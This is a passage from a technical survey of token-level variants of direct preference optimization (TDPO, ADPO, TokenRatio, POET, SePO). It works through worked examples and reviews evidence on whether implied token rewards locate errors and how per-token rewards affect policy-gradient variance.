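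$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}.$$

This policy chooses each token as if the reference policy were going to finish the response. In the two-token example, both openings then have an average reward of 1, so the policy starts with A half the time and gets a penalized return of 1.217. DPO's optimal policy starts with A 60.7 percent of the time and gets 1.240.

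To turn this into a loss, Zeng and colleagues need $A_{\text{ref}}$ in terms of the policy. The normalizer $Z(s)$ depends on the prefix, so it doesn't cancel between two responses that have diverged. But subtracting the average over tokens at the same prefix removes it:

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

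For the second token of AA, this is 0.566 + 0.434 = 1, which is how far its score of 2 exceeds the average after A. The first version of the loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_i m_i-\delta\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is $\beta$ times the summed divergence along the rejected response, minus the same quantity for the preferred one.

TDPO uses the advantage $A_{\text{ref}}$. Since $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+V_{\text{ref}}(T(s,a))$, this is the original reward shaped with $V_{\text{ref}}$ as the potential, so the two are in the same equivalence class. DPO uses the soft value as the potential instead. Both losses can fit the same preferences exactly, but they produce different policies.

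The second version multiplies $\delta$ by a constant $\alpha$, usually 0.5, and blocks the gradient through the preferred response's divergence. Changing $\alpha$ alone would still give potential shaping, with a first-A probability of 0.554 in the example. Blocking the gradient has a larger effect, because the loss then pushes even a policy that predicts every preference correctly towards the reference.

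On dialogue data from the AI company Anthropic, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO was 59.4 percent accurate, the first version 60.1 percent and the second 67.3 percent. The entropy of the responses, a measure of their diversity, rose from 3.20 with DPO to 4.73 with the first version and 4.92 with the second. The derivation therefore accounts for most of the gain in diversity but little of the gain in accuracy.

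### Autoregressive DPO: one comparison per position

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, object that the original DPO derivation introduces next-token probabilities only after it has produced the loss. They agree that asking people to score single tokens in unfinished text is unrealistic. But DPO has no separate reward model, so they see room for a more detailed implicit reward. Their method, ADPO, gives each prefix a reward $r^*$, applies the Bradley-Terry model at every position and multiplies the resulting probabilities. The loss becomes

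$$-\sum_i\log\sigma(m_i).$$

The only difference from DPO is that the sum is outside the log-sigmoid. However, the product no longer defines a complete preference model, because the probabilities of the two verdicts need not add up to 1. For example, if there are two evenly balanced positions, each response wins with probability ¼, so the total is only ½.

The policy in the derivation is a softmax over the *immediate* reward:

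$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z^*(s)},$$

where $Z^*(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula contains no value for the next prefix. Its result therefore depends on how $r^*$ divides the response total, as the two-token example shows.

| Division of the same totals | Probability of first A | Penalized return |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 0.500 | 1.217 |
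| Worst-case reward | 0.269 | 1.006 |
| Best-case reward | 0.731 | 1.206 |
| DPO's implied token reward | 0.607 | 1.240 |

All four divisions predict the same preferences between finished responses. With the worst-case reward, the policy is barely better than the reference policy, whose penalized return is 1. Only a division that already includes the soft values, as DPO's does, gives the sequence-level optimum.

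### Prefix-wise shifts are not potential shaping

Oi and colleagues treat two prefix rewards as equivalent if they differ by any function of the prompt and the earlier tokens:

$$r'(s,a)=r^*(s,a)+f(s).$$

This shift adds the same amount to the reward of every possible next token, so it doesn't change the softmax at that prefix. But it also adds $\sum_t f(s_t)$ to the response's total reward. Unlike in potential shaping, these terms don't cancel along the response, and their sum can differ between responses once they diverge.

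For example, let $f(A)=-3$ and let $f$ be zero elsewhere. AA's total falls from 2 to −1 and AB's from 0 to −3, while BA and BB keep their totals of 1. AA was the best response and now ranks below BA and BB, although the two rewards count as equivalent. Both kinds of change have one free number per unfinished prefix, but they rarely coincide. If the model can stop at any point, the only prefix-wise shift that preserves all comparisons of whole responses is adding the same constant to the reward of every possible first token.

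This affects three steps in the argument for ADPO. The first is the derivation of the loss. If the comparison used $r^*$ itself, the difference in reward at position $i$ would be

$$m_i+\beta\log Z^*(s_i^w)-\beta\log Z^*(s_i^l).$$

The normalizers cancel where the two responses first differ, because both tokens follow the same prefix. After that point the prefixes differ, so the normalizers need not be equal. Appendix A removes them by replacing $r^*$ with a shifted reward whose normalizer is 1 at every prefix. This is a valid way to define a new loss, but it changes the preferences being modelled. When the whole score is assigned to the last token, the second tokens of AA and BA have rewards of 2 and 1, so the model predicts that judges prefer AA 73 percent of the time. After the shift, the rewards are 0.566 and 0, and the prediction is 64 percent.

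Appendix B argues that ADPO preserves the optimum of the penalized objective. The argument adds the prefix terms along each response and normalizes over all complete responses, which gives DPO's optimal policy. But ADPO's formula normalizes over tokens at each prefix. In the example, with the whole score at the end, the first A has a probability of 0.607 when normalizing over responses and 0.500 when normalizing over tokens at each prefix.

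The remaining step, in Appendix C, contains an error about what a policy can represent. The proof shows that any prefix reward equals a log ratio plus $\beta\log Z^*(s)$, but the main theorem then adds up the log ratios and wrongly assumes that the extra terms don't affect the total. The theorem's conclusion that log ratios can represent every class of response-level rewards is still true, because Rafailov and colleagues prove it with a soft-value argument that uses potential shaping.

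### What the ADPO loss learns

ADPO could still be a useful loss without this justification. It applies the label for the whole response at every position, so at the first position the model learns how often responses with one opening beat responses with another. Suppose the training data contain every pair of different responses in the two-token example equally often. AA beats each response starting with B 73 percent of the time, and AB does so 27 percent of the time. The average is 50 percent, so the loss gives the first A a probability of 0.50. If the data contained no AB, the probability would be 0.731. The credit for an opening therefore depends on how often each continuation appears in the training data. With unlimited data, DPO's solution doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, as long as the pairs connect all the responses.

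The losses also differ in how quickly their gradients shrink as the margins grow. At the start of training every margin $m_i$ is zero, so ADPO and DPO have the same gradient. DPO scales the gradient from every token in a pair by $\sigma(-\sum_i m_i)$, while ADPO scales the gradient at each position by $\sigma(-m_i)$. If 256 positions each have a margin of 0.05, DPO's factor is about 0.000003 and ADPO's is 0.49.

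Oi and colleagues tested ADPO on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, mostly by dividing each response into 256 segments and comparing segment with segment. ADPO was 1.1 to 3.7 points more accurate than DPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate on harder competition problems. Standard deviations over three training runs were at most 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.73 on the harder set. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges answers to instructions, ADPO won 45.8 percent of comparisons with 128 segments and 44.6 percent with 256, against 40.3 percent for DPO, after a correction for length.

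These gains seem real, but they don't show that the prefix-wise model is right, since the longer-lasting gradient could also produce them. Raising $\beta$ should make DPO's factor shrink sooner and widen ADPO's lead. But raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 widened the lead on GSM8K for two models and narrowed it for the other two.

### TokenRatio: keeping the term that doesn't cancel

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, also compare the tokens at each position, but they account for the difference between the prefixes. Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), aims for the same target policy as TDPO. One variant scores a token by $Q_{\text{ref}}$, so the difference in score is

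$$d_t=m_t+\beta\log Z(s_t^w)-\beta\log Z(s_t^l).$$

Computing $Z$ exactly is impractical, so a small network attached to the language model estimates $\log Z$. Another variant scores tokens by $A_{\text{ref}}$ and replaces the normalizers with the divergences that appear in TDPO.

The loss averages a function of $d_t$ over positions, up to the length of the shorter response. Nguyen and colleagues derive a family of such functions, including $-\log\sigma(d_t)$ up to a constant factor. The setting in their experiments corresponds to $(e^{-d_t}-d_t-1)/4$. The slope of this function never falls below ¼ in magnitude, so the loss keeps widening the margins even longer than ADPO's does.

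The correction avoids attributing the whole preference to the next token when the preferred response already has the better prefix. In an ablation on Llama 3 8B, it improved the average score over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. DPO scored 66.2, TBPO without the correction scored 68.4, and the two corrected variants scored 70.4 and 70.5. About half the gain over DPO therefore depends on the terms that ADPO's derivation removes. On Mistral 7B the total gain was smaller, from 59.3 to at most 61.0.

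Nguyen and colleagues say the variants nearly tie because both estimate the same correction. But $\beta\log Z(s)$ equals $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ plus $\beta$ times the divergence, so the corrections agree only when the two prefixes have the same $V_{\text{ref}}$. The variants are based on different assumptions about preferences, and these benchmarks apparently don't distinguish between them.

They also prove that minimizing the loss recovers the target policy. The proof assumes that preferences between tokens follow the token-level model, but the only labels are for whole responses. Suppose AA scored 5 instead of 2. Responses starting with A would then average 2.5, compared with 1 for B, and the token-level model would predict that A wins 82 percent of the time. But if the training responses came from the reference policy, those starting with A would win only 63 percent of comparisons with those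 starting with B, because the logistic function flattens out and AA's large lead adds little to its win rate.

### POET: comparing equal-length prefixes

Comparing prefixes avoids the problem with normalizers. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO gives early tokens too little weight. Models are least certain at the start of a response, and early mistakes affect everything that follows, but hundreds of later tokens dilute the first few tokens' contribution to the total.

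Xiao and colleagues' preference model scores a prefix by the reward collected so far plus the soft value of what remains. This score equals the sum of the implied rewards up to that point plus $V(x)$, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The probability of preferring one $k$-token prefix to another is therefore $\sigma(\sum_{i\le k}m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the first response's implied reward at token $i$ minus the second's. They prove that a policy that fits these comparisons is DPO's optimal policy.

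Nobody has labels for such prefixes, so the practical method, prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET), reuses the labels for whole responses. It cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one and applies the ordinary DPO loss. In the two-token example all responses have the same length, so POET changes nothing. Shortening a response is safe only if it rarely reverses the preference. Xiao and colleagues tested this by having models complete the shortened responses and scoring the results with a reward model. The preference stayed the same in 91.4 to 98.5 percent of cases, depending on the data.

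They also found that the difference in quality between preferred and rejected prefixes appears early and then levels off, and concluded that the difference in $V$ becomes negligible. That doesn't follow, because if all the reward comes at the end, one prefix is better than another because its $V$ is higher, and that difference stays large. But POET doesn't need this step, because the implied rewards already include $V$.

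On AlpacaEval 2, POET raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 12.9 to 24.7 percent with Mistral 7B. With an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, the corrected rate rose from 65.9 to 70.4 percent, but the uncorrected rate fell from 63.3 to 58.2 percent. On a test of harmful requests, Mistral's share of safe responses rose from 45.2 to 82.1 percent, which fits the idea that a refusal is usually apparent from the first few words.

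Equal length may matter more than a focus on early tokens. SamPO, a competing method, computes the reward from a random subset of positions to reduce the influence of length. It raised the same Mistral result to 22.4 percent without favouring early tokens. Cutting each response to half its own length reached only 17.2 percent, compared with 24.9 percent when POET equalized the lengths before halving them.

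POET can fail when truncating the responses changes which one is preferred. It lowered the win rate by 2.8 points on a dataset where truncation preserved the preference order in 93.8 percent of cases. Xiao and colleagues warn against using it for tasks such as mathematics, where the final answer may decide the preference.

### Dividing by response length

Some losses account for response length by dividing the score by the number of tokens, $|y|$. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference policy, uses the score $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Dividing DPO's log ratio in the same way gives $\hat r(x,y)/|y|$.

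Once divided by response length, the score is no longer a sum of per-token rewards that depend only on the prefix and the token. The first token's implied reward would be divided by 10 in a 10-token response and by 100 in a 100-token response, but the length is still unknown when the model writes that token. A developer could give the divided score as a reward at the end of the response, but that would be a different sequence-level reward than the total. For example, a 100-token response with a total of 2 would score higher than a 200-token response with a total of 3, because their averages are 0.020 and 0.015.

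Dividing by length also stops potential shaping from cancelling. Shaping changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by $-\Phi(x)$, but after division the change is $-\Phi(x)/|y|$, which varies with length. Two per-token rewards can therefore predict the same preferences when summed but different ones when averaged.

Dividing log ratios by response length also changes the trained policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one with one token and the other with three, and the reference policy gives each a probability of ½. If $\beta=1$ and judges' choices imply that one response is better by one point, DPO gives the better response a probability of 73 percent, regardless of its length. Fitting the same judgments with length-divided log ratios gives it 79 percent if it is the longer response and 87 percent if it is the shorter.

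SimPO still beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in experiments by both Oi and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues, scoring 44.7 percent to DPO's 40.3 on an instruction-tuned Llama model and 20.0 to 12.9 on Mistral. If the original labels favour long answers just for being long, preserving the response totals also preserves that bias.

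## Do the implied rewards find the tokens that matter?

All of these losses turn a preference between two responses into rewards for their tokens. None of the derivations shows that the tokens with low rewards are the ones that made a response worse, because a comparison of whole responses doesn't identify those tokens. Training might still give mistakes low rewards, but only experiments can show whether it does.

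The first evidence came from a few examples. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on comparisons of Reddit summaries, then inserted two errors into a correct summary. In the original, someone asks for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and is offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The edited version changed the offer to 250,000 and the position to management. When they coloured each token by its implied reward, both false details stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. The second error stood out even though it came after the first, so the implied rewards weren't simply lower for every token after an error.

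Rafailov and colleagues called this a qualitative observation and asked for larger studies. Another possible explanation is that the reward penalizes unusual text. This would highlight the same tokens, because an offer of 250,000 is unusual after a request for 38,000 to 45,000. Dividing by the reference policy's probability corrects for text that both models find improbable, but not for any further drop in probability caused by DPO training.

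Later work addresses three separate claims: that implied totals rank whole responses well, that implied token rewards are low at the mistakes, and that using these rewards improves training or search. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. In the two-token example, the worst-case and best-case rewards rank every response identically but credit different tokens of AA. Token rewards can also improve training when they pick out something other than mistakes, such as tone.

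### Ranking whole responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implied totals with explicit reward models, which produce a score through an added output layer. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90 percent of experiments, and the implied totals were 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less at worst.

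Other tests changed one thing at a time. In one, the prompts stayed the same, but Llama 3 models wrote the responses. In another, the reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, repeated the comparison with six other models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. For chat, they trained on the UltraFeedback dataset and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. For mathematics, they trained on RewardMATH and treated a different set of mathematics problems as the change of wording. The table gives the percentage of pairs each kind of model ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50.

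| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics problems | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implied total does worse when the wording changes, but better when a model trained on chat is tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work. Rafailov and colleagues had already noted that DPO models classified reasoning answers well on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

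The two studies disagree about held-out pairs from the training dataset. Lin and colleagues found explicit reward models and implied totals about equally accurate, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on chat. The training setup probably matters. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 72.2 percent accuracy for DPO on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which is much closer to Razin and colleagues' result for explicit models than to their result for implied totals.

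### Why a paraphrase can reverse the ranking

An experiment by Razin and colleagues is evidence against a common explanation for the gap, that DPO is harder because raising the implied total of a good answer also means making the model more likely to write it. They used the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, because such a route is much easier to check than to produce. Pythia 1B, trained on implied totals, distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit model, but it never generated a correct cycle. This can happen because an implied total depends only on the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference policy's. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to one in a million, the reward is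 large, but the model will still almost never generate that answer.

Their own explanation is based on how a training step on one pair changes the reward of a different response. If the network's internal representations of text stay fixed, an explicit model's reward for the different response rises when that response's representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Representations capture much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer usually gains reward too.

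For an implied total, the effect also depends on the exact tokens. Let $a$ be a token of the new response, chosen at prefix $s$, and let $b$ be a token of the preferred training response, chosen at prefix $u$. The effect of training on $b$ on the reward of $a$ is proportional to the similarity of the two prefixes' representations times

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi(a\mid u)-\pi(b\mid s)+\sum_c\pi(c\mid s)\,\pi(c\mid u),$$

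where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that at both prefixes the model is equally likely to write "Yes" or "Sure" and never writes anything else. If the preferred response says "Yes", then $\rho$ is ½ for "Yes" and −½ for "Sure". Training pushes the synonym down exactly as hard as it pushes the original up, because they compete for the same probability.

Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed representations and one-token responses, an implied reward is never more than 50 percent accurate on tokens absent from training, however good the representations are.

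In a controlled experiment, they also let the representations change. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implied totals were right about 2 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so training on one wording of agreement had taught the models to score other wordings below disagreement.

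An implied total is the sum of its token rewards, so if a paraphrase reverses the ranking, some of those token rewards are misleading too. A token in a good answer can get a low reward just because the training data expressed the same point in different words.

The wording account doesn't explain everything, because the explicit model still did better when Lin and colleagues switched from Reddit posts to news articles, which was mainly a change of subject.

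### Finding the first error

Mathematical solutions allow a direct test of whether rewards locate errors, because an expert can say which step goes wrong. ProcessBench, a benchmark described in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), contains 3,400 cases in which human experts marked the earliest faulty step or confirmed that every step was right. The earliest error is the natural target because later steps build on it. If a solution computes a wrong length and then correctly squares it, it is unclear whether the squaring is an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore counts every prefix that contains the first error as wrong.

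*SCAN* (2025) explains that the ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of how often a model accepts a fully correct solution and how often it picks the right step in a faulty one. A model that never reports an error scores zero. A program that accepts half of all solutions at random, and otherwise picks one of eight steps at random, would score 11, because it would correctly judge 50 percent of correct solutions and about 6 percent of faulty ones.

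*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports results for the implicit process rewards of Yuan and colleagues, who score a step by summing the implied rewards up to its end. The average score was 23.8, and scores on the four parts of the benchmark ranged from 16.9 to 30.3. Scoring each step by its own tokens alone raised the average to 25.4, about what a model would get if it judged a quarter of the correct solutions and a quarter of the faulty ones properly. The rewards therefore carry some information about location, but far too little to rely on.

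Counting only the current step's reward helps because high earlier rewards can hide a low one. If the first three steps have implied rewards that sum to 1 and the fourth has −0.6, the running sum is still 0.4, which makes the fourth step look fine.

These scores come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and they depend on how the evaluation uses rewards to judge whether a step is correct. The usual conversion applies the logistic function to the reward and treats the result as the probability that the step is correct. But with the $\beta=0.05$ that Yuan and colleagues used, this barely separates a serious mistake from a neutral step, even when the model is perfectly trained. A step that cuts the reference policy's chance of success from 50 percent to 1 percent has an implied reward of about −0.2, which converts to a 45 percent probability of being correct, compared with 50 percent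 for a neutral step.

A better cut-off might recover some accuracy. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) evaluates outcome-trained reward models on ProcessBench, using the scoring rule and cut-off that work best for each model on the benchmark's grade-school problems. Results from a tuned cut-off are not comparable with results from a fixed one.

Locating errors is also hard for models designed to score steps. On *PRMBench* (2025), which covers several kinds of reasoning error, people scored 83.8 and Skywork-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, scored 65.1.

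Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by inserting an error at a known place and checking where the reward falls most sharply. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with altered solutions to grade-school problems. In its published example, the reward stays positive through the valid steps, drops at the first wrong one and stays low afterwards. But that reward comes from imitating expert solutions, so the example doesn't show that DPO's rewards would do the same.

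For DPO itself, the remaining evidence consists mostly of single examples, and they conflict. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* shows the token rewards for one pair of answers to a question about rearranging numbers. DPO's rewards were imprecise, while a modified method, DPO-BMC, gave higher rewards to important words such as "descending order" and penalized the incorrect tokens in the losing answer. DPO-BMC's total reward was only 1.4 points more accurate than DPO's at ranking held-out pairs, so two models can rank responses about equally well and still assign quite different rewards to individual tokens.

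### Training on the tokens with extreme rewards

Training methods can use implied rewards without first showing that the rewards mark mistakes. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used them to choose which tokens to train on. GPT-4 had scored responses token by token, and in preferred responses to instructions the top 35.6 percent of tokens held 80 percent of the reward, which suggested that a minority of tokens carries most of it.

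The SePO method first trains a small "oracle" model with DPO, using about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs in the main experiments. It then uses the oracle's implied rewards to score every token in the data. Finally, it trains a second, usually larger, model on only the highest-scoring 30 percent of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30 percent in each rejected one.

SePO had the highest length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all five models in the experiments. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, its rate was 17.5 percent, against 13.7 for DPO and 16.4 for SimPO. SimPO is more similar to SePO than DPO is, since both SimPO and SePO use a loss that omits the reference policy and divides by length. SePO's lead over SimPO was 1.1 points on this model and 0.8 on the 7-billion-parameter version.

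Even that small lead may not come from choosing the right tokens. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens used to train the 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 8.4 percent with a tenth of the tokens to 14.8 percent with half. It stayed at about 14.7 percent as they added more, so leaving out half the tokens made little difference. The baselines all train on every token, so comparing against them doesn't show how well training on a random 30 percent would work.

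Two other experiments give better evidence that the oracle's choices matter. In the first, worse oracles produced worse models, which would not happen if all tokens were equally useful. Pythia 6.9B reached a win rate of about 14.8 percent with a 1.4-billion-parameter oracle but about 5.7 percent with a 70-million-parameter one, hardly above the 5.0 percent it had before preference training. An oracle trained on too little data could leave a model worse than it started, and larger models needed better oracles.

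The second experiment used older, lower-quality preference data. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on all the tokens lowered its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 12.0 percent to 10.6 percent with DPO and 11.4 percent with SimPO. Training on only the selected tokens with SePO raised it to 13.6 percent. Selection seems to help most when much of the data is not worth training on.

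Neither experiment shows that the selected tokens contain the mistakes. SePO was the best method in 70 percent of comparisons on writing, conversation and general questions, but in only 40 percent on mathematics and code, where a single wrong token can most clearly ruin an answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning the model needs to learn. The oracle may also be better at finding tokens that affect style than tokens that make an argument fail.

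The paper also offers a theorem that an oracle trained on a random sample of the data underestimates the full reward on average. The proof assumes that if the samples are unbiased, the policies trained on them average to the policy trained on all the data. This doesn't follow, because training isn't a linear operation. Even if it did, the theorem is about the reward of whole responses, so it wouldn't show that the oracle ranks tokens correctly.

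### Choosing and labeling responses

Yuan and colleagues tested implicit process rewards by using them to choose among finished solutions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the reward model on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Three other models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model picked the solution whose worst step scored highest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions.

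| Method of choosing a solution | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own probabilities, no reward training | 45.8 |
| Implicit rewards trained with KTO, a loss for unpaired responses | 45.7 |
| Step labels from sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd method) | 47.8 |
| Implicit rewards trained with DPO | 50.4 |

DPO's rewards beat a method that needed far more computation to label individual steps. But the original model's probabilities, without any reward training, already gave more than half of the improvement over a single solution, and training with KTO gave no further improvement.

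Training and scoring without a reference policy gave almost the same average, 50.3. Removing the reference can change every token's reward, since it supplies one of the two probabilities in the log ratio. The average hardly changed, so choosing among finished solutions must be a weak test of how the reward is divided among tokens. Adding step labels to the training also made little difference.

A model that scores solutions well can still be bad at writing them. On its own, the original Llama model solved 45.2 percent of the test problems. After DPO training it solved only 25.8 percent, although it had become the best at judging other models' solutions. This fits Razin and colleagues' result that a model can recognize correct answers without being able to produce them.

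Developers can also use implied totals to label new training data. Lin and colleagues started with a Gemma 2B model that won 10.1 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons after DPO. They then ran two more rounds of DPO, using a reward model to compare the model's new responses. Labels from the implied total raised the win rate to 11.1 percent, and labels from an explicit reward model raised it to 13.9 percent.

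Searching harder for outputs with a high implied reward eventually lowers their quality, as it did when Rafailov and colleagues widened their beam search. The wider search produced overlong summaries. GPT-4, which evaluated them, tends to rate long answers more highly, so quality may have fallen by more than was measured.

### Lost prospects and real mistakes

Even with perfect training, a token's implied reward would not show whether the token is correct. In the two-token example, the first B has an implied reward of −0.240, although it is an acceptable choice that guarantees a score of 1. Its reward is negative because choosing it gives up the chance of AA. Wherever the trained policy differs from the reference, some token must have a negative reward, even if every option is acceptable.

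The more often the reference policy makes a mistake, the smaller the implied penalty, so its most habitual errors are the hardest to detect from implied rewards. Suppose that $\beta=1$, and that a mistake rules out a correct answer while avoiding it guarantees one. If the reference policy makes the mistake 1 percent of the time, the soft value before that point is 0.994, so the mistake has an implied reward of −0.994. If it makes the mistake 99 percent of the time, the soft value is 0.017 and the implied reward is −0.017. The better choice then gets a large positive reward, but that choice doesn't appear in a solution that contains the mistake.

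A small $\beta$ reduces this problem. With $\beta=0.05$, the two slips have implied rewards of −1.00 and −0.77. But a small $\beta$ has the same drawback as the ProcessBench cut-off. Any prefix from which success is still barely possible keeps a high soft value, so a step that ruins the solution in 99 cases out of 100 receives only a small penalty.

A fair test has to separate these effects from the wording problem. Starting with the salary summary, an experimenter could compare the false offer of 250,000 with the true offer written in an unusual way, such as "thirty-eight grand". The two edits should be chosen so that the reference policy assigns them equally low probability. A reward that tracks errors should be low only for the false offer, and rewording the rest of the summary should not change this result. The test would need hundreds of such pairs, with some errors early and others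 late.

To test whether a low reward reflects a drop in soft value, the experimenter could sample many continuations from the reference policy before and after the token, score them, and estimate the change in soft value directly. If the reward matches this change but misses the experts' error marks, it is working as the theory predicts but measures something different from what the experts marked. If it matches neither, the model has failed to learn the reward from its training data.

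The comparison also needs baselines that use the same information. One is the reference model's own probabilities, which did well in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Another is *FreePRM* (2025), which also trains only on final outcomes. It first labels every step of a correct solution as correct and every step of an incorrect one as wrong, then allows for the resulting labeling errors. If the implied reward finds errors no better than those crude initial labels, its derivation offers little practical advantage. The cut-off should be chosen on separate data, and the test must include correct solutions, because otherwise a model could score well by reporting errors everywhere.

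Finally, the highlighted tokens should stay much the same when training is repeated or runs a little longer. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implied reward during a DPO run. The overall ranking moved steadily towards its final order, but the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints only partly matched the final top fifth. In a separate run that tracked the importance weights its own method learns, the early and final top fifths overlapped by 33.6 percent, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. A method that selects tokens once, from a single checkpoint, may therefore train on a rather different set than it would have chosen a few thousand steps later.

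## What a per-token reward changes in reinforcement learning

Dividing a response's total reward differently among its tokens doesn't change which response is best, but it can change how quickly and reliably training finds it. Reinforcement learning estimates each update from a limited sample of responses, and two ways of dividing the same total can give the same update on average while one gives much noisier estimates. Many algorithms also discount, clip or rescale rewards, in which case the average updates can differ too.

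### The gradient of a single final score

The *policy gradient* is the change in the model's weights that raises the expected score fastest. For a response scored as a whole, it is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

REINFORCE estimates this average from sampled responses. Since the log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens,

$$R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t).$$

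The left side treats the response as one action, while the right side treats each token as an action and multiplies its gradient by the final score. The two sides are equal for every sampled response, not just on average. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that subtracting an estimate of the prompt's average score from $R$ gives a gradient in the classical token-by-token form.

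With a general per-token reward, an algorithm can multiply each token's gradient by its *reward-to-go*, $G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}r_k$, the sum of rewards from that token to the end. It can ignore earlier rewards because the prefix already determines them, and multiplying a token's gradient by anything the prefix determines adds zero on average:

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla 1=0.$$

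If the whole score comes at the end, the reward-to-go is $R$ at every token, which gives the whole-response gradient again.

### Potential shaping as a baseline

Potential shaping changes the reward-to-go to

$$G'_t=G_t+\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_t)=G_t-\Phi(s_t),$$

because the intermediate potentials cancel and the potential of the finished response is zero. The prefix determines $\Phi(s_t)$ before the model chooses the next token, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A quantity subtracted in this way is called a *baseline*. The result holds for every policy met during training, so it is stronger than the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy.

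In the two-token example, take the uniform policy with no penalty for departing from the reference. Let $z$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B after the prefix A. A small increase in $z$ raises the log probability of A by half that increase and lowers the log probability of B by the same amount. The table shows each response's contribution to the gradient for $z$ under three rewards that all give a given response the same total. The "fine and refund" reward subtracts 10 points when the first token is A and adds them back on the next token.

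| Response | Probability | Whole score at the end | One point paid early | Fine and refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | ¼ | 2 × ½ = 1 | 1 × ½ = ½ | 12 × ½ = 6 |
| AB | ¼ | 0 × −½ = 0 | −1 × −½ = ½ | 10 × −½ = −5 |
| BA or BB | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Variance | | 0.19 | 0.06 | 15.19 |

All three rewards push the model towards AA at the same average rate. But compared with giving one point early, estimating the gradient to the same precision takes three times as many samples when the whole score comes at the end, and 243 times as many when a penalty is given and later cancelled.

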